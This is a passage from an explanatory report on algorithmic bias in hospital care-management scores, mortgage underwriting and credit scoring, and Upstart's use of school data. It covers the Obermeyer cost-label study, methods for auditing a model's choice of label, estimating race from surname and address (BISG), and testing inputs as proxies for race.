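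Both results follow if one group spends less per illness. Suppose white patients cost $8,000 a year for each chronic condition and Black patients $6,400. A white patient who costs $32,000 then has four conditions, and a Black patient at the same cost has five. A perfect forecast of cost would give both the same score. In the paper's notation, a score R is calibrated across white (W) and Black (B) patients for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]. The hospital's score roughly met this condition for cost but not for illness.

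An audit that calculated only the impact ratio would have missed the problem and might have concluded that the model favoured Black patients. They made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile but only 11.9% of the sample, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the model selected fewer of them than their illnesses warranted. To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

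Two hypothetical patients show how this happens. Anna and Ruth are both 58, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease, heart failure and depression. Anna has a car and paid sick leave. Last year she saw four specialists and had a planned operation, and her insurer paid $31,000. Ruth works hourly shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic. She saw her family doctor twice and went to the emergency room once, and her insurer paid $9,000. The model predicts that Anna will cost $33,000 next year and Ruth $12,000. If the 97th percentile falls at $30,000, Anna gets a nurse to help organise her appointments, while Ruth's doctor gets a message suggesting the programme might help her. A year later the insurer has paid $34,000 for Anna and $11,000 for Ruth, so the forecasts prove accurate when checked against the bills.

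### Why equally ill patients cost different amounts

Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for white patients, because Black patients were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers controlled for the specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. One would expect this pattern if they got less routine care and more treatment once an illness had become serious.

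Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on earlier research for other explanations. Poor patients may have no transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know that a symptom needs attention. Race can also affect care directly. Studies have found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in how much pain they think those patients can tolerate. Black patients also tend to trust the health system less. Some researchers trace this to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

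The best evidence for a direct effect of race comes from an experiment in Oakland, California, in which researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Because the assignment was random, differences in the patients' incomes or health are unlikely to explain this result. The hospital's own data do not show how much each cause contributed to the gap in spending.

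### Auditing the choice of label

Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who both worked on the study, later joined four others to turn it into a procedure for hospitals and regulators. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) begins with the decision that a score informs. Before looking at any data, the auditor writes down what an ideal score would measure for that decision. For care management, this is the patient's need for care that extra help could improve. The auditor then finds out what the model actually predicts, which staff may not know. In the guide's example, the head of a hospital team says that the tool predicts "risk", and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs.

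The auditor next needs a measure of the true goal that is independent of the label. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, sets three conditions for this measure. It must not be calculated from the label or the data used to construct the label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must come from outside the model's data pipeline. The hospital study mainly used the number of active chronic conditions, and the researchers repeated the comparison with blood pressure and laboratory results.

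The choice of measure depends on the decision. At another medical center, the team audited an emergency room's triage score, which partly reflects the resources a patient is likely to use. The team asked emergency doctors and nurses which critical conditions they would not want to miss, then looked for those conditions in patients' records. The triage score caught these conditions more often in white patients than in Black patients.

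Once the auditor has a measure of need, they sort patients into bands by score and calculate each group's average need within each band. If the averages differ, one group has to be sicker than the other to get the same score. Finally, the auditor trains new models on labels closer to the true goal and checks which patients they select. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, excluding race, and tested them on the rest. The table shows what the top 3% of patients under each model accounted for.

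| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for a smaller share of total spending, which could matter to a programme meant partly to save money. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and the models trained on the two labels were almost equally good at finding the patients who would incur those avoidable costs.

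No retrained model came close to the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance. The figure therefore measures the mismatch, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by changing the label.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from each band of scores, in the same numbers as the doctors did, would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

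The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on existing records, so it does not show how patients would have fared under the new score.

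A hospital whose best available label is cost can still rank patients better by choosing inputs carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data from the study to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well each model identified people who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. They concluded that leaving out some inputs can make a score both fairer and more accurate about the true outcome, as with neighbourhood in a model of rearrest.

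The *Playbook* warns that no basic check will reveal a wrong label, because a person must first decide what the right one would be. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, developed a test that relies less on such judgement. It estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If that amount differs widely between "high-cost" Black patients and "high-cost" white patients, the label is probably picking out different kinds of people in the two groups. With a sample of 1,024 patients, the test flagged total cost and avoidable cost as biased labels but not chronic conditions. The test can help people choose among available labels, but a label could pass and still measure need poorly, for instance if it missed the same illness in everyone.

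### Regulators' responses and the continued use of cost

New York State's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the model, on 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study. They identified the product as Impact Pro. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", wording that reflects the legal concept of disparate impact.

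In a July 2024 memo, the same financial regulator told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reported that insurers must look for a less biased alternative if a test shows a disproportionate effect on a group. The memo covers underwriting and pricing, not how insurers choose patients for extra care.

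In 2020, Congress requested a review of health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. That wording suits medical formulas that include a patient's race better than Impact Pro, which left race out. Guidance for developers has dealt with the label more directly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

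*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a nationally representative survey, where models trained to predict high spending inherited a racial bias that simple adjustments reduced. Obermeyer's team could not publish the hospital's records, but it released a dataset of artificial patients. Researchers still test audit methods on it, as *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) did. Such tests can improve the methods, but they do not independently confirm the original finding.

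Health care algorithms still commonly predict cost or use of care in place of need. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, requires care management in nearly every state. These care management programmes typically choose 3% to 5% of members by predicted cost or hospital use, according to Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*. The researchers question the assumption that the patients at highest risk benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator may cost a great deal but gain little from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot.

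Sheth and colleagues followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. Some clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only about a fifth. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than the 188 the researchers would have expected. The estimated reduction was 65 visits for Black patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 106 for white patients, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects may be equal. The study did not assign clinics at random, and four of its five authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. The new method reordered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of hospital use, so people who seldom reach a hospital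 could be missing from both rankings.

Some new models are still judged by cost. The model in *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) ranks people by predicted spending on cardiovascular care, as a possible alternative to body mass index (BMI) in deciding who should get weight-loss drugs. The top quarter of patients in its ranking accounted for 39.3% of costs, compared with 22.7% for the top quarter by BMI. Impact Pro would probably also have done well on this kind of test.

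Cost is easier to defend as a label when the purpose is to set payments. Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers more for members it expects to cost more. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, built a model that predicts costs more accurately than the government's formula. The model put 15.8% of Black patients and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the existing formula. The new shares almost exactly match the shares in the lowest tenth of actual spending. Because the model reproduces the spending gap more accurately, insurers could receive less money for patients who already get less care. Shenfeld and colleagues call for a study of these effects before Medicare adopts such a model.

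### Records of illness also depend on access

Replacing cost with diagnoses does not entirely remove the problem, because doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. If nobody has tested Ruth's kidneys, her record lists four illnesses while Anna's lists five, and a model trained on diagnoses will again rank Ruth lower. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with diabetes. A model trained to predict diagnoses underestimated the risk of having the disease in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

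Other health data have similar faults. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* found that records of family illness were less complete for Black patients. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are also less accurate for some racial groups, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

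The *Playbook* concedes that its preferred measures depend on access to care, but argues that they are much less biased than cost. Missed diagnoses probably do not undermine the study's main finding. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the true gap at the same score is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8. Laboratory results could overstate the gap, because they exist only for people who had the test. If Black patients tend to get tested only once they feel ill, those with results will look sicker than Black patients as a whole. The guide therefore recommends comparing as many measures as possible. In the hospital study, diagnoses and most of the laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

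The objection is more serious for the remedy. The manufacturer's 84% reduction was measured using recorded conditions, so the new label could close most of the recorded gap and leave more of the real one. Under *RISED*, if no available measure of need meets the three conditions, auditors should treat the result only as informative until someone obtains a better measure. A hospital could get one by examining a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely see a doctor.

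## Mortgage approvals and sparse credit histories

People who have borrowed little have short credit records. US mortgage lenders rely heavily on these records, and they refuse Black applicants about twice as often as white applicants. Economists disagree about how much of that gap comes from lenders treating similar applicants differently. There is also evidence that credit scores are less accurate for some groups, which would disadvantage their members even if every lender followed the scores impartially.

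### How underwriting software reaches a recommendation

Most US mortgages go through a government-related programme. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy loans from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans, mainly for people with small deposits or low credit scores, and the Veterans Administration (VA) guarantees loans for military families. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) describe the application process in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* A lender first checks the borrower's credit score and stated income, and may discourage weak candidates from applying. Applicants then supply payslips, tax returns and bank statements, and staff enter the details into an automated underwriting system, most commonly Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter.

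The software estimates the risk of default with a statistical model. Its inputs include late payments, the length of the credit history, credit card use, savings, the size of the deposit and the share of income spent on debt. The software also checks whether the loan meets the programme's rules, such as the maximum loan size. If the application passes both checks, the software recommends approval. Fannie Mae publishes the list of inputs but not the formula. The software is not allowed to use race or proxies for group membership, such as postcode, and a federal regulator reviews Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems every quarter.

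A human underwriter makes the final decision. The underwriter may refuse a loan that the software recommended if the lender could not confirm the applicant's income or the house turned out to be worth less than expected. The underwriter can also approve a loan against the software's recommendation, for instance after a good explanation of an old missed payment. Many lenders add their own stricter requirements, called overlays.

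### What the public records show and omit

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most lenders to report their mortgage applications. About 4,768 institutions filed records for 2025, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. The public files give each applicant's race, sex and income, the loan amount, the area and the lender's decision. Since 2018 they have also included the ratios of debt payments to income and of the loan to the property's value, and the reason for any refusal. Regulators also receive credit scores and the underwriting software's recommendations, but withhold them from the public. Even the confidential files omit applicants' savings and whether borrowers repaid.

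Lenders refused 14.0% of white applicants, 20.1% of Hispanic applicants and 27.4% of Black applicants in the latest year covered by NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025). In 2008, during the financial crisis, the figures were 26.6%, 42.9% and 49.4%. The gap between the Black and white refusal rates has shrunk from 23 percentage points to 13, but their ratio has risen slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0. Refusal rates for most types of mortgage fell in 2025, according to Clark's *Mortgage Denial Rates Largely Decline in 2025* (2026).

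Refusals account for only part of the gap between Black and white applicants. The data company iEmergent calculated that about 40% of applications from white borrowers in 2025 did not end in a loan, compared with more than 50% of those from Black borrowers. Some applicants withdrew or never completed the paperwork. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) examined more than 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete application, after adjusting for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood.

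### Attempts to separate bias from recorded risk

In 2021 the news organisation The Markup published *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, in which Martinez and Kirchner used the public records to compare applicants with similar finances. They analysed more than 2 million applications in 2019 for conventional home purchase loans, which exclude FHA and VA loans. Holding 17 factors constant, they found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants. The American Bankers Association and other trade groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the reporters could not obtain.

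The objection matters because lenders use credit scores, which differ between groups. Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year loans, using the confidential files, which included credit scores and software recommendations. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points before rounding. The average Black applicant's credit score was about 40 points lower than the average white applicant's.

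The gap between Black and white applicants fell to 4.3 points when the researchers compared people with the same software recommendation. It fell to 2 points when they also controlled for credit score, debt, deposit, income, lender and location. For Hispanic applicants, the gap shrank from 3.1 points to 1 point. An influential study of lending in the early 1990s, which also used detailed data on applicants' finances, had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

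Part of the remaining gap may reflect facts missing even from the confidential files. The software does not use race, yet it was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded finances, so it must have used other information, such as savings. That information may not have predicted risk equally well in both groups.

Bhutta and colleagues ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they refused white applicants with a given financial profile, to test whether lenders' own requirements could explain the gap. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants, with a correlation of 0.63, and the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders also had fewer borrowers who fell behind on payments. The researchers concluded that strict rules about savings and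 other unrecorded factors caused at least some of the gap. Strict lenders could still be biased, because a lender with more requirements has more opportunities to apply them unevenly.

Another approach is to compare prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the default risk of the mortgages they buy from lenders and charge for it according to a published schedule, so any further difference in interest rates should not be compensation for default. Using this method, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on purchase loans and 0.036 more on refinancing. On a $200,000 purchase loan, that is about $158 in the first year. In the published version, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) put the total cost at more than $450 million a year.

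On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, racial differences in interest rates were similar at online and other lenders, although online lenders had smaller differences on some FHA loans. The 2019 version of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues reported no discrimination in approvals by online lenders, but estimated that discrimination across the market had led to between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015. By contrast, Bhutta and colleagues found that unexplained gaps in refusals in 2018 and 2019 were, if anything, larger at online lenders.

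Much of the disagreement about approvals stems from whether estimates account for credit scores. According to Bhutta and colleagues, the 2022 paper's estimated refusal gap of 7 to 10 points does not. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, Garcia and Garriga (2026) also used public files without scores, covering more than 30 million home purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. They found that Black applicants were 7.8 points more likely to be turned down than white applicants with similar recorded finances at the same lender. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reported that an economist at a federal banking regulator, using data that included scores, found gaps of 2 to 3 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

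How a result is stated also affects how large it sounds. If a white applicant has a 5% chance of refusal, an applicant whose chance is 80% higher has a 9% chance, a difference of only 4 percentage points. The researchers also define discrimination differently. Bartlett and colleagues count price differences that credit risk does not justify, even if they arise because a lender charges more to people who are less likely to shop around. Bhutta and colleagues look only for disparate treatment of applicants with the same risk factors, and do not examine whether the weight given to each factor is justified.

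The best available evidence on disparate treatment in approvals comes from data that include credit scores, and it suggests that such treatment now explains a small part of the gap. It is less informative about how applicants fare before a decision. Bhutta and colleagues excluded applications that borrowers withdrew or left incomplete, and they found signs that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service. They also took credit scores as given, so their method would not detect scores that were less accurate for one group than for another.

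### Noisier scores for people with thin files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, using credit records for 50 million people. They used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Among non-minority mortgage applicants, the score rated a person who later fell at least 90 days behind on other credit as riskier than a person who did not 86.3% of the time. Among minority applicants, it did so 80.5% of the time. The score was also less accurate for people with low incomes.

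One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the scoring model, which might fit the majority better because it had more examples of them or because it could not use race. To test this, the researchers built their own models from 219 items in credit reports. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the two groups equal weight in training.

Differences in the credit files themselves better explained why scores were less accurate for minority applicants. VantageScore ranked pairs correctly 72% of the time among people with only one or two accounts, compared with 85% among people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have fallen seriously behind on payments in the past, which made their later behaviour harder to predict. Such differences accounted for 46% of the accuracy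 gap between minority and non-minority applicants. Most of the rest arose among people who had never defaulted, possibly because minority workers' incomes are more exposed to recessions, which makes a first default harder to predict.

Noise alone can reduce the number of loans a group receives, as in the earlier example of short credit files. A fuller example uses a range of scores instead of two ratings. Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants. In each group, true creditworthiness, measured on the same scale as the score, follows a bell curve with an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 50. The lender wants to lend to people whose true level is at least 680, which is 274 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, but it has only their scores, which contain random errors. These errors have a standard deviation of 25 in Group A, whose members have long credit files, and 50 in Group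 B, whose members have short ones.

A lender that knows a score is noisy will give it less weight and assume the applicant is closer to average. Its best estimate is

estimate = 650 + w × (score − 650), where w = 50² / (50² + error²)

and "error" is the standard deviation of the errors. The weight w is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Someone with a score of 700 therefore has an estimated level of 690 in group A, and gets the loan, but 675 in group B, and does not. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants in each group, where "strong" means a true level of at least 680.

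| Applicants | Group A (long files) | Group B (thin files) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, approved | 202 | 137 |
| Strong, refused | 72 | 137 |
| Weak, approved | 49 | 61 |
| Weak, refused | 677 | 665 |
| Total approved | 251 | 198 |

The lender wrongly refuses half of the strong applicants in group B and about a quarter of those in group A. It also makes more bad loans in group B, so noise costs the lender money too. The effect on approval rates depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off were only 620, most people would qualify, and thin-file applicants would benefit from being assumed to be near the average. The lender would approve about 80% of group B and 75% of group A, but would still wrongly refuse more strong applicants in group B.

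To estimate how less precise credit scores affect mortgage approvals, Blattner and Nelson built a model in which lenders combine the score with other information. They estimated that the standard deviation of the scores' errors was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved 37.4% of minority applicants and 54.5% of others. In the model, equally precise scores for both groups would have raised the minority approval rate to 45.4%, narrowing the gap from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. For low-income applicants, more precise scores would have narrowed a gap of about 18 points by less than one point, partly because lenders would also have stopped approving some risky applicants.

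The estimate of one half is less certain than the finding that scores are noisier. To make it, the researchers assumed that creditworthiness and errors follow bell curves and that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are. They also measured approval rates indirectly, counting people as refused if a mortgage lender checked their credit and no new mortgage followed within nine months. The refusals therefore include some people who changed their minds, which helps explain why the approval rates are so much lower than in the HMDA records.

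Noisy scores are compatible with the small gap that Bhutta and colleagues found between applicants with the same score. Lenders can treat two people with a score of 700 identically even though the score is less reliable for one of them. The disadvantage can also persist, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build the record that would make their next score more accurate.

### Who gains from machine learning

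Lenders have traditionally predicted default with simple formulas that add up the effects of separate factors. Machine learning models can also account for combinations of factors. For example, a small deposit might raise the risk of default much more for someone with an irregular income than for someone with a steady one. Accounting for such combinations lowers the estimated risk for some borrowers and raises it for others.

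In *Predictably unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on about 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare a simple model, logistic regression, with alternatives. The main alternative was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under the random forest than under the logistic regression, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

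Fuster and colleagues found that most of the difference came from the model's greater flexibility in relating the permitted inputs to default, rather than from its ability to reconstruct race from other inputs without a race column, as in the postcode example. Removing group proxies would therefore probably not eliminate the difference. The researchers predicted a more favourable effect on access, with machine learning enabling some people in disadvantaged groups to get a mortgage for the first time, even as it gave lower interest rates to groups that already paid less.

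Better prediction also did little to close the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants in Blattner and Nelson's tests. VantageScore ranked pairs of applicants correctly 82.9% of the time for non-minority applicants and 77.4% for minority applicants. Their best machine learning model raised these figures to 88.7% and 84.0%, which narrowed the gap by less than one percentage point.

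### Refused applicants who would have repaid

Selective labels make such errors hard to detect. In the hypothetical lender's records, 31% of group B borrowers are weak (61 of 198), compared with 20% of group A borrowers (49 of 251). Group B looks riskier, although the two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy. The 137 strong group B applicants whom the lender refused are missing from its repayment data. Credit analysts call attempts to fill in such missing outcomes "reject inference".

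Blattner and Nelson tracked how refused mortgage applicants repaid their other debts. About 91% had some form of credit. Of these, 36% fell at least 90 days behind within two years, compared with just under 10% of approved applicants. Most refused applicants therefore kept up with the debts they had, but this does not prove that they could have afforded a mortgage. Among mortgage borrowers, only 42% of those who fell seriously behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, and many who missed mortgage payments had kept up with their other debts.

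The researchers also used a natural experiment. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators periodically examine how well banks serve low- and moderate-income areas, and banks lend more freely in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank made 10 extra loans and had 3 extra defaults, for example, the default rate among people it would normally have refused would be 30%. For refinancing loans, the estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, compared with averages of 5.5% and 4.2% for all borrowers in those groups. Most people just below the usual standard would therefore have repaid, at least for the first two years. The similar rates provide no evidence that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard, but the minority estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The method does not measure default rates among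 people far below the cut-off.

The prospects for adding data are mixed. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that ordinary credit reports often omit, but the accuracy gap between groups did not shrink. Fannie Mae has since added rent payments to its software, and it examines the money going in and out of applicants' bank accounts when no applicant on the loan has a credit score. These changes more directly target people who have borrowed little. Bhutta and colleagues could not assess the use of rent payments because their data predate it.

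The most direct remedy would be to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see who repays. None of these mortgage studies included such a trial, and it would be expensive. Blattner and Nelson assume that a lender loses 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults. At that rate, each default on a $200,000 mortgage would cost the lender $80,000, and the borrower could lose their home. A lender could run the same test much more cheaply with small personal loans.

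## School data in loan decisions at Upstart and Earnest

Some lenders supplement credit files with education data when assessing people who have borrowed little. Upstart, an online platform that assesses and prices consumer loans for banks, uses details of applicants' schooling. Earnest, a student loan company, once scored applicants partly by the loan default rate at their college. Critics argued that both practices penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Upstart let outside experts test its model for more than three years, and Earnest settled with a state attorney general after an investigation.

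### Why a school can predict repayment and track race

A 23-year-old with one credit card has a short, noisy credit file, but a lender can roughly estimate her future earnings from her college. Suppose that 5% of high earners and 15% of low earners default, whatever their race. At a northern college 70% of graduates become high earners, and at a southern college 40% do. The default rates are 8% for northern graduates and 11% for southern ones. A lender that cannot yet observe the graduates' incomes will predict default better if it knows the college.

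Now suppose that most students at the northern college are white and most at the southern college are Black. The college is then a proxy for race as well as a predictor of repayment, and a model that uses it will rate the average Black applicant as riskier than the average white applicant. It will also misjudge individuals. A southern graduate with a high income has a 5% chance of default, but a lender that relies on her college will estimate 11% because it judges her by her classmates.

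Many US colleges have a distinct racial make-up. Historically Black colleges and universities were founded before 1964, and their main mission was to educate Black Americans. Federal law also recognises Hispanic-serving institutions, where at least 25% of students are Hispanic. If employers discriminate against graduates of these colleges, or if those graduates come from families with less money to fall back on, the college's record will reflect that.

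### Upstart's agreement with its critics

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that applicants from minority-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Several Democratic senators then wrote to Upstart and other companies about their use of education data. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. No regulator ordered the arrangement, and Upstart did not have to accept the monitor's recommendations.

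Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) explains the methods and gives the first results. Two later reports with the same title, from 2022 and 2024, cover the search for a fairer model and the dispute that followed.

Upstart changed its use of school data before any testing began. It had grouped colleges by their students' average scores on the SAT and ACT, the main US entrance tests, then switched to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model would therefore treat it like a college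 outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000.

This makes the two groups of colleges equal on average, but the adjustment stops at the 80% line, so a college where 75% of students are Hispanic gets none. If its graduates earn $44,000, the model treats it as 12% below average. Upstart told the monitor that the lower federal thresholds would have brought in too many colleges, including much of the University of California. More than 400 met Upstart's own definition. Nobody outside the company knows how much these changes helped, because the monitor tested only the revised model.

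Upstart's model estimates how likely each applicant is to default and how likely they are to repay early, which costs the lender interest. Upstart converts these estimates into an interest rate and rejects the applicant if the rate is above the maximum of every bank for which they are eligible. Most of the inputs come from ordinary credit files. The education inputs available to the model in 2021 included the incomes of graduates of the applicant's college, the applicant's highest level of education and the year of their latest degree.

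### Estimating race from surname and address

Lenders rarely record race except for mortgages, so the monitor used estimates of race that Upstart supplied, which came from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB has used the same method in its examinations of lenders.

The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then revises those proportions using the applicant's address. For each racial group *r*, it calculates

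P(*r* | surname, area) = P(*r* | surname) × P(area | *r*) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

where P(area | *r*) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the applicant's area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's area is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the applicant is Black with probability 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%. If the same person lived in an area that was home to 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 white Americans, the probability would be 0.4 / 2.8, or 14%.

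The auditor can then use the probabilities as weights, so the first applicant counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. Alternatively, the auditor can assign people to a group only when the probability passes a cut-off such as 80%, which would leave this applicant out. Upstart's data used weights for race and an 80% cut-off for sex, which was estimated from first names.

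The formula assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname has no connection with where they live. It also treats loan applicants as typical of the people who share their surname and area. Even when every probability is correct, the weights can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, all either Black or white. Half have an 80% chance of being Black, and the other half have a 20% chance. The lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 75% of white applicants wherever they live, so the true impact ratio is 0.80.

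The auditor sees 630 approvals in the first half and 720 in the second. Weighting them gives an approval rate of 64.8% for Black applicants and 70.2% for white applicants, and an impact ratio of 0.92. The gap shrinks because each group's total now includes some of the other group's decisions. The error would instead widen the gap if Black applicants were approved more often than white applicants with the same estimated probability.

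Relman Colfax gave no error rates for Upstart's estimates. The firm did not test for disparities affecting American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants, because BISG is too unreliable for those groups.

### The test for proxies

The monitor first looked for close proxies, which are inputs whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected trait. Using one counts as disparate treatment. The definition is narrower than that of a group proxy, because an input can reveal something about race and still not be a close proxy if it also helps predict repayment among people of the same race.

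To find out how much Upstart's inputs revealed about race, the monitor trained models to predict each borrower's race from them. It scored the models with the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it assigns someone to a group with what share of the group's members it finds. A perfect model scores 1. Guessing at random in proportion to each group's size scored 0.434. A simple regression that used all the inputs scored 0.495, and a random forest scored 0.480.

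The monitor also ranked the inputs by how much each one revealed about race. None scored above 0.1, and a common threshold for concern is 0.3. If any input had passed that threshold, the monitor would have trained Upstart's model separately on white and non-white applicants, with and without that input. An input that improves predictions only when the model is trained on both groups together is probably acting as a proxy for race.

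A similar test for age shows that the method can detect a strong relationship. Guessing which borrowers were 62 or older scored 0.062, while the regression scored 0.557. Graduation year was among the inputs that stood out. These inputs still improved predictions when the monitor looked at younger and older borrowers separately, so they were not solely proxies for age. Relman Colfax nevertheless advised Upstart to blur graduation year further by treating all values beyond a certain point as the same, and Upstart did so.

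The result for race is reassuring about single inputs, but the models were predicting estimated race, and errors in those estimates would have lowered their scores. A ranking of single inputs also cannot show how a machine learning model combines them. The table gives an invented example with 400 borrowers, half of them in group B.

| Members of group B | Large student debt | Small student debt |
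|---|---|---|
| College with high graduate incomes | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| College with low graduate incomes | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

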